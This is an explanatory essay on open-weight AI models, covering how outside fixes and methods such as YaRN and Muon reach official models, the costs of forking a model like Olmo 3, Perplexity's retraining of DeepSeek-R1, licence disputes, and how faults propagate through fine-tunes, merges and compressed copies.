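Some fixes go into shared software instead of a developer's own files. Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) listed eight problems that affected people running or training Gemma, Google's open-weight model. In one, software calculated each token's position in a number format that can represent only every 32nd whole number between 4,096 and 8,192, so neighbouring tokens may be given the same position. Hugging Face corrected this in version 4.38.2 of its software library, which people use to run models from many developers.

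A developer may also receive conflicting suggestions. Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it uses an external tool, and the chat template controls how much of that reasoning goes back into the model later. In a pull request titled *fix*, a contributor proposed keeping the reasoning for longer, because dropping it forced the computer to reprocess about 27% of the text it had stored. An automated report, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, recommended removing earlier reasoning, because repeating it could send the model into a loop. The accompanying test used a cut-down derivative rather than Google's own model, and it looped in four of twelve runs with the original template and in none with the new one. Each proposal changes one line, but Google has to work out whether either would cause new problems for other users.

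The repository for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models holds example code for running the models and for tools such as a web browser. In the repository's instructions, OpenAI writes, "Outside of bug fixes we do not intend to accept new feature contributions." People who build something new can add it to a list of related projects. The instructions include no procedure for proposing a change to the weights.

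### A method that started on Reddit

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of about 2,000 tokens, too short for a long report. In 2023, people who ran these models on their own computers looked for ways to extend the window. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) describes how several of their methods first appeared in Reddit posts.

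LLaMA and many other models encode word order with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. RoPE treats the numbers that represent a token as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest may need more than 50,000. The difference between two tokens' angles shows how far apart the tokens are.

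When a model is trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest-rotating components of its rotary position embeddings turn through only a small part of a circle. In a longer text they reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's output breaks down.

A blogger known as kaiokendev and a group of researchers independently proposed slowing all the rotations that encode a token's position by the same factor. To read four times as much text, the model runs every rotation at a quarter of its normal speed, so token 16,000 gets the angles that token 4,000 had in training. But the model relies on the fast rotations to tell neighbouring words apart, and slowing them makes those words look much more alike.

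A Reddit user called bloc97 suggested leaving the fastest hand alone, slowing the slowest by the full factor, and slowing the others by amounts in between. This is NTK-aware scaling, named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory that helps explain why networks struggle to learn fine detail from slowly changing signals. It requires changing only one number. For a model with *D* numbers arranged in pairs, hand *d*, counting from zero, normally turns through

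*b*^(−2*d*/*D*)

radians per token, where *b* is 10,000. To extend the window by a factor of *s*, the method replaces *b* with

*b* × *s*^(*D*/(*D*−2))

With 128 numbers and a fourfold extension, *b* rises to about 40,900. The fastest hand still turns one radian per token, because *d* is zero and so the exponent is zero. The slowest hand turns at exactly a quarter of its old speed.

The best value of *b* was hard to predict, so bloc97 offered a more explicit rule as a pull request on GitHub. For LLaMA models, a hand that completes more than 32 turns within the training length keeps its speed, one that completes less than one turn slows by the full factor, and those in between slow by an intermediate amount. YaRN combines this rule with a small adjustment that concentrates the model's attention more on the most relevant tokens.

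These are the resulting speeds in a hypothetical model with 64 hands, trained on 4,096 tokens and extended to four times that length:

| Tokens per full turn before the change | Speed if all hands slow equally | Speed with NTK-aware scaling | Speed with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| About 630 | 25% | 49% | 38% |
| About 54,000 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Peng and Quesnelle, who used the names bloc97 and emozilla, wrote up the methods with colleagues from EleutherAI and elsewhere. They extended LLaMA 7B's context window sixteenfold and tested the model on general-knowledge questions, where guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 35.7%. Slowing all the rotations in its position encoding equally cut this to 25.9%, while YaRN scored 30.0%. Treating groups of rotations separately, without YaRN's extra adjustment, scored 32.7%, but YaRN was better at predicting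 long texts.

Extending LLaMA 7B's context window to 32,000 tokens took 128 hours of processor time, or about $256 at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier. At that price, people outside the large labs could test such ideas on a real model, but only because Meta had released the weights.

Official developers soon used the methods. According to Peng and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 7B used a version, posted on Reddit by emozilla, that adjusts the speeds as a text grows. They also count Meta's Code Llama as an example. Its developers raised *b* to 1 million, but Meta called this an "adjusted base frequency", so its researchers may have reached the idea independently.

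The clearest later case is Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained with YaRN. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model has an extension factor of eight and a window of up to 64,000 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) also cite the YaRN paper.

A method can outlast the model it was developed on. Anyone can apply the YaRN formulas to a new model that uses RoPE, even one trained from scratch, which isn't possible with an old task vector.

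### Learning from other labs

Training recipes travel in a similar way. After each batch of text, a program called an optimizer decides how to change the weights. A widely used one, AdamW, adjusts the size of the step for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues described in a 2024 blog post that *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) cites, works on a whole table of weights at once and evens out the strength of the change in different directions. For example:

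```
proposed change          after Muon
   4    0                  1    0
   0    0.5                0    1
```

The first direction would otherwise change eight times as much as the second. The optimizer then scales the whole table to set the overall size of the step.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used Muon to train most parts of its V4 models and kept AdamW for the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits Muon with faster and more stable training. It cites Jordan's post and a 2025 paper by Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, on using Muon for large language models. DeepSeek left out a safeguard from the Moonshot paper because V4's design already prevented the problem the safeguard addresses.

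DeepSeek's researchers refined the recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) by applying Muon separately to the weights of each attention head. A layer contains several heads, each of which can pick out different relationships between tokens. This change worked better, and the paper reports that the developers of two competing models, GLM-5 and Kimi-K3, had found the same advantage. A method from a blog post thus became part of several official models, after different companies had tested and changed it.

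Lambert (2026) argues in *How open model ecosystems compound* that this exchange saves the labs a lot of money. He estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that research and development takes about 80% of the computing needed to build a leading model and the final training run about 20%. A lab that spends $100 million on computing in those proportions would save $20 million, as much as the final run costs, if other labs' reports let it skip a quarter of its experiments. Lambert thinks China's labs benefit most, because the leading ones all publish detailed reports and can avoid repeating one another's failures.

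Lambert calls this the closest thing model building has to open-source software, but he doesn't think it is very close. Software users share the work of fixing bugs and adding features, whereas the developer of an open model bears nearly all the cost, and publication mainly makes the next model cheaper to develop. The labs also withhold some of their work. Lambert notes that AI companies often turn open tools into better private versions, and that nobody has published a full recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

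The exchange also leaves out most users. The Cornell computer scientist Yoav Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that training a model takes expensive hardware and energy as well as labour. A company with thousands of processors can act on DeepSeek's report, but a Welsh teacher who wants a better model mostly has to wait for someone else to train one.

The teacher could contribute data, but its use is hard to trace. If he published a million Welsh sentences and Alibaba trained the next Qwen on them, he would probably never know, because Alibaba describes its training data only in general terms. InstructLab's public build process made contributions easier to trace.

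Nvidia does more than most large companies to make this possible. It publishes the training code for its Nemotron models and as much of the data as it legally can, according to Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*. Outsiders can then improve the data or code for the next model, much as Marin's contributors do. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help, since companies that train and run their own models need chips.

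### Estimating how much developers learn

These cases show that outsiders' work can reach official models, but not how much difference it makes. Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to estimate this in *Competing for the Future of AI*. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025, using monthly counts of derivatives on Hugging Face and a combined benchmark score from 0 to 1.

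In Jamison and Yu's economic model, a developer first chooses how open to make its AI model. The more open it is, the more people may build on it, and the developer learns from their data, bug reports and methods. That makes its next model better, which attracts still more people. Jamison and Yu distinguish this gain, which comes in the next generation of the model, from Linux, where contributors improve the program itself.

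They estimated the effect by comparing 62 pairs of successive models. Leaving aside chance and each developer's usual level, the equation is

next score = 0.51 × current score + 0.0005 × current derivatives + 0.034 × log of the next model's size

If two models from the same developer have the same score, but one has 100 more derivatives, the equation predicts that its successor will score 0.05 higher than the other's, provided the successors are the same size. That would be a large gain, since the average score in the sample was about 0.25.

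The evidence for it is weak, though. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so zero effect remains plausible. The 62 pairs come from only five developers, too few to estimate the uncertainty reliably. The relationship also can't hold for large numbers of derivatives, because 2,000 would add a full point to a score that can't exceed 1. The highest number of derivatives in this part of the data was 178.

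The bigger problem is that derivative counts and benchmark scores both rose over the period. Hugging Face grew very quickly, and new models improved for many reasons, including better data and more computing power. The equation accounts for the next model's size and for lasting differences between developers, but not for general progress over time. The figure of 0.0005 can be read as the effect of learning from users only if nothing else raised both numbers. A developer that hired good researchers and spent more on training might well have attracted more derivatives and released a better successor without learning anything from the derivatives.

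Jamison and Yu also don't measure whether any knowledge returns to the model's developer. A compressed copy, a careless fine-tune and an excellent one might each count as a derivative. Unsloth's repair of Phi-4 would affect the count only through any derivatives it encouraged.

They then asked why companies open their models, and concluded that the immediate benefits cover less than half the cost. They attribute the rest to expected improvements in later models. This result also depends heavily on assumptions, because they have no direct data on what openness costs a company. They chose a cost that would explain the companies' behaviour in a simplified model with no future benefits, assuming that each new adopter was worth 2.5 units. When they included future benefits, they estimated the value of each new adopter at about 0.03. They acknowledge that repeating the calculation with the new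 figure gave unstable results. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the size of the estimates enormously, though future benefits remained the larger part.

They also found that greater openness went with more derivatives for weaker models, but with fewer once a model scored above about 0.43. They suggest that strong models are too large for many people to run themselves, so openness attracts fewer users. If so, a company with a very good model has less reason to share it, which could limit how long this arrangement lasts.

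### What contributors can expect

Software maintainers, such as those of SQLite and Ladybird, also turn contributors away. But the author of a rejected patch can apply it and publish the improved program the same day. A corrected chat template can be published just as quickly, and repaired copies of Phi-4 were available to Unsloth's users while Microsoft was still testing. A better optimizer or a million Welsh sentences can improve a model only through a training run, and for an official model the developer decides when that happens and what to include.

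The developer also decides how to release an improvement. Google updated Gemma 4 to fix faulty tool calls and answers that ended too soon. On one test of telecoms customer service, the 31-billion-parameter version's score rose by 10.1 points to 62.7%. According to The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs*, after Google published the update, users objected that it was still called Gemma 4 rather than 4.1, because they wanted to be able to tell which version they were using.

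Useful work rarely gives an outsider any authority over a model, whereas a trusted kernel contributor can become a maintainer and decide which patches to accept. Peng and Quesnelle got citations for YaRN, but no say in what Alibaba or Ai2 trained next. A stricter licence wouldn't have helped them much, because copyright protects their code but not the formulas, which other developers can implement themselves.

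The benefit may also end up in a closed model. OpenAI can apply what it learns from gpt-oss users to its GPT models, whose weights it keeps private. Lambert notes that closed labs can also learn from open labs' published work, though he expects them to gain less because they are usually some months ahead. Permissive software licences also let companies put outsiders' code into closed products, but the code stays in the original project, where everyone can still use it. Someone who reports a fault in an open model may find it fixed only in a successor they have to pay to use.

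## Whether users can fork a model and carry on without its developer

Software users who disagree with a steward's choices can leave by starting a hard fork. Someone who downloads Meta's or DeepSeek's weights can keep running that version and can usually change its behavior, but producing a next version that people would choose over competing models is much harder.

Voss, in *The Model You Cannot Fork*, writes that users sometimes have the right to fork a model but almost never the ability. Voss means the ability to take the model apart and rebuild it, which is more than most software forks require. OpenTofu's developers, for example, started from Terraform 1.5.7 rather than from scratch. Someone forking a model can likewise start from the last published weights, so how far they can develop those weights matters more than whether they can rebuild the model.

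### Keeping a released version

When a company shuts down a closed model, its customers lose access on a date the company picks. A team with the weights on its own machines can keep using the model for years. The model's training data will become outdated, but the team can partly make up for this by including newer documents in its prompts.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops, which can have 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per weight, the weights alone would fill 816 of their combined 1,024 gigabytes. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is impractical to run locally because it has 2.8 trillion weights.

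People can also pay a hosting company to run a model for them. Seven platforms offered Muse Spark Open on its first day, so their customers don't need Meta to keep a service going, but they need at least one host that finds the model worth running. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) warn in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that such hosting may not last and that companies can revoke their terms.

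Licences can limit what people do with weights they already have. Tan and colleagues note that Meta's Llama licence is explicitly revocable, unlike most open-source software licences in practice. Voss says the licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. RedMonk points out that it's legally unsettled whether copyright applies to weights, so it isn't clear how far such terms bind anyone.

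### Retraining DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. China requires AI models to uphold what it calls core socialist values. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how R1 tended to refuse questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the status of Taiwan, or to repeat the official position.

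Perplexity, an American company that makes an AI search engine, wanted R1's reasoning without the censorship. It retrained the model and published the new weights as R1 1776, under the permissive MIT licence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* outlines the method:

1. Experts identified about 300 topics that China censors.
2. Perplexity built a program to recognise text about those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information.
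3. It produced a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style.
4. It fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and answers.

Perplexity then tested the model on about 1,000 sensitive questions, with people and AI models judging the answers. The original R1 had censored around 85% of such questions, but the judges found no censorship in R1 1776's answers. The retraining did little damage to the model's other abilities. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition fell from about 81% to 79.8%, and its scores on three other standard tests changed by a few tenths of a point. Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, *R1 1776*, describes its reasoning as on par with the original's.

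Outsiders found that the change was less complete. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) describes tests of Perplexity's free service that March. The model discussed most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed, and it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that compressing a smaller version of R1 1776 brought back refusals that the uncompressed version didn't make. Perplexity's own service had a similar problem, which the company had fixed by 8 April. China Media Project did its tests before that date, so compression may explain some of what it found.

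*Six misconceptions about large language models* also reports that other teams have reduced R1's refusals. It concludes that the censorship is more than a surface layer over a neutral model, but isn't permanent. With a closed model, outsiders often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a separate filter.

Perplexity thus changed something that DeepSeek had little freedom to change, and it didn't need DeepSeek's permission. In software terms, it repaired a fault downstream. But DeepSeek had done all the pretraining, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) notes that the company did not publish R1's training data. Perplexity could therefore only train the finished model to answer differently. It couldn't search the original data for official propaganda, remove what it found and train again.

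If Perplexity wanted the same change in a later DeepSeek model, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the tests. Few others have built on R1 1776. Its page shows about 57,000 downloads in a month but only 11 fine-tunes.

### The cost of a next version

Few developers publish enough detail to show what continuing a model would cost, but Ai2 did in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It trained the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. Renting the cluster for that long at $2 per processor-hour would cost $2.75 million.

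The stage-by-stage times in the paper allow a rough breakdown at the same price:

| Stage | Processors and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days | $1.95 million |
| Further pretraining on selected text, including mathematics and code | 1,024 for 1.5 days | $74,000 |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 for 1 day | $49,000 |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to reason and follow instructions | Whole cluster for 9 days | $442,000 |

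These add up to about $2.52 million. The remaining roughly $230,000 is for the half of the cluster that the main run didn't use in its first 9.5 days. The post-training figure is an upper estimate, because some of those runs used only part of the cluster. Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to make Olmo 3.1 Think, which would add about $226,000.

An ordinary open-weight release gives users the trained weights, but they can't go back and change the earlier stages of training. Sometimes they can't even start from the base model, the version before post-training. Alibaba has not released the base version of Qwen3 32B, for example, so anyone who fine-tunes that model has to build on Alibaba's post-training.

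Ai2 published much more, including the training code and copies of the model from throughout its training. Someone who wanted Olmo 3 to know more Welsh could take the copy from the end of the main pretraining and rerun the later stages with Welsh text added. At the prices above, this would cost about $565,000, less than a quarter of what starting over would cost.

They could also change the main pretraining, since Ai2 published the text it used and a larger collection of 9 trillion tokens to choose from. They would have to pay to rerun that stage, but could first test the change on smaller samples that Ai2 provides.

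Researchers have already used earlier OLMo releases in both ways. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes retraining a 1.5-billion-weight model from scratch with ten experimental changes. The retraining otherwise followed the original recipe closely, so comparing the two models could reveal the effects of the changes. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) started from published copies saved at different points in pretraining. As its title suggests, more pretraining can make a model harder to adapt, so the best starting point for a fork may be an earlier copy, which most developers don't publish.

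The $2.75 million leaves out staff and most of the research. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on smaller models before applying it to the large one. Lambert roughly estimates that the final run takes about a fifth of all the computing for leading models. If that were true here, the computing would total nearly $14 million. Anyone forking the model could save much of that by reusing Ai2's recipe.

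A group of companies like the one behind OpenTofu could probably afford a training run like Olmo 3's, which cost about as much as employing 14 programmers for a year at an assumed $200,000 each. The resulting model might also be respectable for its size, since Olmo 3 Think 32B came close to Qwen3 32B on reasoning tests after training on about a sixth as much text.

### How far post-training can go

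A fork can sometimes make a large improvement without any new pretraining. DeepSeek took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and trained it on reasoning examples that R1 had written. Ettinger and colleagues tested the result alongside Alibaba's own models:

| Test | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B | DeepSeek's version | Alibaba's Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 15.7% | 70.3% | 80.8% |
| Programming | 49.9% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
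| Less widely known facts | 28.0% | 26.7% | 30.7% |

DeepSeek's version was far better than Alibaba's at mathematics and programming, so it was a worthy successor for those purposes. It was slightly worse at recalling facts, which a model learns mostly in pretraining. Alibaba's next official model beat it on all three tests.

DeepSeek also had an advantage that most downstream users lack, because it had already trained the much larger model that wrote the examples. Other people can also train a model on a strong model's answers, which is called distillation, but some licences restrict it.

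Competing with the largest models takes far more computing. Muse Spark Open has about 25 times as many weights as Olmo 3 32B, although it uses only 42 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek put the cost of computing for V3, the model it made R1 from, at $5.576 million. Voss cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $192 million to train, and that the cost of the most expensive training runs has grown about 2.4-fold each year since 2016. At that rate, if a fork's developers spent $10 million on a competitive model one year, they would need to spend $24 million the next year to keep the same relative position.

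Users of a small or specialised model may not need to keep up with the developer's newer models. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model to summarise medical notes could use it for years. But people who want a general model as good as the latest official one would need a new sponsor to spend a lot of money on each generation.

### The licence for Stable Diffusion 3

Image generators are a good test of whether users can pressure a developer without producing the next version themselves. Users of Stability AI's earlier Stable Diffusion models shared many of their adapters and fine-tunes on a site called Civitai. In June 2024, the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium under a new licence that made it free only for non-commercial use. Small creators could pay $20 a month for commercial use, with a limit of 6,000 images a month.

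Within days Civitai temporarily banned the model and everything made from it, because it worried that the licence gave Stability AI too much power over fine-tunes, and perhaps even over other models trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3. Later that month, Civitai and two other organisations announced the Open Model Initiative to develop openly licensed alternatives. In early July Stability AI replaced the licence with one that allowed free commercial use by anyone with annual revenue below $1 million.

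The response to Stable Diffusion 3's licence looks a lot like the response to Terraform's new licence, except that the developer backed down. Terraform's users could fork an earlier, almost identical version that was under an open-source licence. Nobody could escape Stable Diffusion 3's terms that way, because the model had been restricted from the start and any fine-tune would have been subject to the same licence. The Open Model Initiative planned to support new models rather than continue Stable Diffusion 3.

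Stability AI was more vulnerable to losing customers. Users could stay with older versions of Stable Diffusion, which already had large collections of adapters, or wait for another developer's model. If the people who made adapters ignored the new version, it would be less useful to everyone else. Civitai's ban made the loss of customers more likely by turning many separate complaints into a coordinated refusal.

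The model was also notorious for drawing people with mangled bodies. When Stability AI changed the licence terms, it acknowledged complaints about the model's quality as well as the licence. It might have had less reason to change the terms if the model had been better.

In August, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, a rival family of image models. The company's founders included several of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion. Like LibreOffice's founders, they took their knowledge of the original project with them, but they trained new models instead of building on the old weights. FLUX.1 came out after Stability AI revised its licence, so the release can't have caused the revision.

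### What Meta released and what it kept

Meta has changed its policy on open weights more than once. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, but RedMonk notes that it never published Behemoth's weights. In spring 2026 it replaced Llama with a new series, Muse, and kept the first model closed. These are its main decisions since then:

| Model | Date announced | Weights |
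|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Spring 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark | August 2026 | Released later |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Released the same day |

*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta would not say at launch whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the two Wonder models the company's most capable and says Meta offers them through its paid online service. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

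Meta has returned to releasing large open-weight models, but not its best ones. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with additional safety training. If so, Meta's own service already had a later version of Muse Spark as well as Muse Wonder. The announcement explains how to fine-tune the model but doesn't offer its training data.

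The licence also limits what a fork could do. According to Lambert's summary, products that use the model must display the words "Built with Muse", users must follow Meta's rules on acceptable use, and a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. The conditions extend to derivatives and to the model's output, so it isn't clear whether someone could safely train a competitor on that output. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. A small developer might accept that risk, but a large company planning to maintain a fork for years would probably be more cautious.

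Llama's users could still run and fine-tune the versions they had when Meta closed its next models. Tan and colleagues found that people were downloading Llama 3.1 8B about 6 million times a month in May 2025, ten months after its release. But by February 2026, Meta's share of new derivatives had fallen to 11% in Lambert and Brand's count, while Alibaba's had risen to 69%.

These figures date from before Meta closed Muse Spark, so the closure can't have caused the move. Other developers had released models that people preferred. People who built on Qwen also gave up the chance to continue from Llama's weights, and ended up in the same position with Alibaba as they had been with Meta.

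Alibaba's policy has changed too. RedMonk notes that the company initially kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed. It later released a version with 27 billion weights under an ordinary open-source licence, and the full version, with 2.4 trillion, under terms that restrict commercial use. Moonshot AI instead tightened its terms, giving Kimi K3 a stricter licence than K2. Switching from an American developer to a Chinese one therefore does not guarantee stable terms.

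### Switching instead of forking

Users who left Llama mostly switched to another developer's model, which is competition rather than forking. The founders of LibreOffice, by contrast, kept the program they had helped to write and changed who controlled it. A company that switches from Llama to Qwen gets a model with different strengths and faults, and has no more say in how the developer trains the next one than it had with Llama.

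Users may have less need to fork a model, though, if they can easily switch to another. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argues that a market stays open when people can easily replace one component with another, whatever the licence on each. His example is Apache, the web server that overtook Netscape's and Microsoft's in the 1990s. Apache was open source, but he thinks its success depended on a design that let anyone add to it without asking permission.

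By this standard, models have an advantage over most software. They take in text and produce text, and many hosting companies offer models from different developers through much the same interface, so a programmer may be able to try a new model by changing its name in one line of code. Replacing a database usually means moving the stored data and rewriting parts of the program.

People switch models quickly when they have the chance. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to models from many developers. According to a report cited by RedMonk, Chinese models' share of business use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. The shift may have been slower elsewhere, because OpenRouter attracts customers who want to change models easily.

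Switching to another model is hardest for the users who have put the most work into adapting their current one, and they probably also understand its faults best. Someone with Llama adapters has to train and test new ones for Qwen, which is only possible if they kept the training data. A company that hasn't fine-tuned anything may still have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit how one model responds.

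Competition may still improve developers' behaviour. Stability AI changed its licence within a month when its users threatened to go elsewhere. Meta may have responded to similar pressure when it released Muse Spark Open. Lambert writes that without this model and another new American one, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) also presents the release as an answer to Chinese rivals. Meta says it released the model because it wants everyone to have access to the best models, but this is hard to reconcile with keeping Muse Wonder closed.

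Developers respond to competition mainly on matters that affect which model people choose. Lambert observes that licences so far haven't determined which models people adopt, so Meta could return with a restrictive licence and still expect many users. Stable Diffusion 3 was different because its licence terms directly threatened people who made and sold things with it.

Competition doesn't help users when every developer does the same thing. None of the 40 prominent models in RedMonk's earlier sample came with published training data or a full enough description of it, so a user who wanted to know what a model was trained on couldn't find out by switching to another of the 40. A user of open-source software with a similar complaint could at least read the source code and, with enough help, change it.

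### If fewer developers release their weights

Switching between open-weight models works only while several developers keep releasing them. RedMonk describes open weights as a tactic, because the companies that publish them usually make their money in other ways. Nvidia sells processors, IBM sells services, and Alibaba and Google hope to attract customers to their cloud businesses. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have less certain ways to recover the cost. "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," said Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business.

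A company can stop releasing weights whenever doing so no longer helps its business, and other companies may decide the same at about the same time. It could also wait longer to release weights after announcing a model. RedMonk found that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after the announcement, while American developers often take 100 days or more. A longer delay gives a company's own service more time without competition from other hosts, and leaves users of the open weights further behind.

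Governments can also remove alternatives. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, senior White House officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. A ban would have removed most of the strongest open-weight models from the American market at once, leaving users far fewer strong models to switch to.

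If the main developers stopped, users would keep the weights they had downloaded. They could fine-tune and merge them, but new closed models would gradually outperform these models. Fully open projects such as Olmo and Marin would matter more, because other people could continue from their data, code and checkpoints. These projects currently have relatively few users. When Llama 3.1 8B was getting 6 million downloads a month, Tan and colleagues counted 900,000 for Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B.

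Tan and colleagues want governments and public institutions to help pay for open models, including the computing needed to run and update them. Public funding has supported such work before. France's national research centre backed BLOOM, which BigScience trained on a French public supercomputer, and Sweden's GPT-SW3 was designed for Swedish and other Nordic languages. Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be inefficient and vulnerable to political or commercial capture. A publicly funded lab could also lose its budget. But if it had published as much as Ai2 does, another lab could continue from its last checkpoint without paying for the main pretraining again.

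## How faults and responsibility pass through derivative models

People who keep using a downloaded model also keep its faults. The developer may publish a corrected version, but that doesn't change the fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies that people have already made from the old one.

### How a fix spreads

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people maintain. A program's developers list the packages it needs and the versions they accept, and a tool called a package manager downloads them. Suppose a calendar program uses a package for reading dates, and the package's maintainers release version 2.3.2 to fix a security flaw. The calendar's developers change one line in their list, rebuild the program and run their tests. If the list already allows any 2.3 release, the next build may include the fix automatically.

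Many projects are slow to adopt upstream fixes. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a package that many Java programs use to record events, fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. A year later many organisations still had vulnerable copies. Some didn't know they used Log4j, because another package they used depended on it.

With a model, the work of spreading a fix depends on where the fault is:

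| Location of the fault | What the developer publishes | What the owner of a derivative has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the model | A new version of the software | Update it |
| Tokenizer settings or chat template | A corrected text file | Copy the correction and test it |
| Weights | New weights | Remake the derivative and test it |

Hugging Face's correction to its software library for Gemma was the easiest kind of fix because it helped anyone who updated the library, including people running fine-tunes. A fault in the weights is much harder to fix downstream because a full fine-tune contains its own copy of every weight.

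Adapters are a partial exception. An adapter's files usually name the base model, and software downloads the two separately. If the base model's developer replaces the weights under the same name, people who download them again will run the adapter with the corrected base. That could repair the fault or break the adapter. The mathematics adapter for Qwen2, for example, lost half its score on Qwen2.5.

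### Tracing one fault

Suppose a base model wrongly tells people that a certain medicine is safe in pregnancy. A teacher fine-tunes the model on Welsh, and a clinic fine-tunes it on medical notes. A hobbyist averages the two fine-tunes, and someone else compresses the result to run on a laptop.

A real fault would usually involve many weights, but a single invented weight can show the arithmetic. The weight is 0.50 in the original base model, and the developer corrects the fault by training the model further until the weight is 0.40. The Welsh training adds 0.02, the medical training subtracts 0.04, and compression rounds to the nearest 0.05.

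| Model | Made from the faulty base | Remade from the corrected base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Welsh fine-tune | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Medical fine-tune | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Average of the two | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Compressed copy | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The clinic's training had moved the weight partway to the right value, but averaging and rounding undid that. Compression can have a similar effect in practice. Rager and colleagues found that it brought back refusals in a smaller version of R1 1776.

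Publishing a corrected base model doesn't correct the models derived from it. The teacher and the clinic have to redo their fine-tunes, then the hobbyist has to redo the merge, and then the fourth person has to compress the result again. If each of these four has an even chance of doing the work, the compressed copy has a one in sixteen chance of getting the correction. A chain of software packages can also delay a fix, but each step usually requires accepting a new version rather than repeating the training.

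The hobbyist could add the developer's correction directly to the old merge, without waiting for the teacher or the clinic. The correction changed the weight by −0.10, and adding that to the old merge gives 0.39, the same as remaking it. But doing this for the whole model uses the same arithmetic as moving a task vector between models and carries the same risk of ruining the result, so the hobbyist would have to test the merge carefully.

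### Flagged models that stay in use

Some faults persist even though they are easy to fix. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged. The usual problem was a file format that lets hidden code run on a user's computer when the file loads. A flag means that loading the model may be dangerous, not that somebody has attacked its users.

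Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of these models appeared in the code of more than 5,000 public software projects despite being flagged. People had used 136 of them as the base for 419 fine-tunes, and flagged models also appeared in more than 1,200 online applications.

One model saved in an unsafe file format classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tunes, some of which inherited the format. Files can be converted to safer formats without retraining the model. But the researchers found no recurring pattern in developers' code of checking where a flagged model came from or making its files safe.

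### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning and merging

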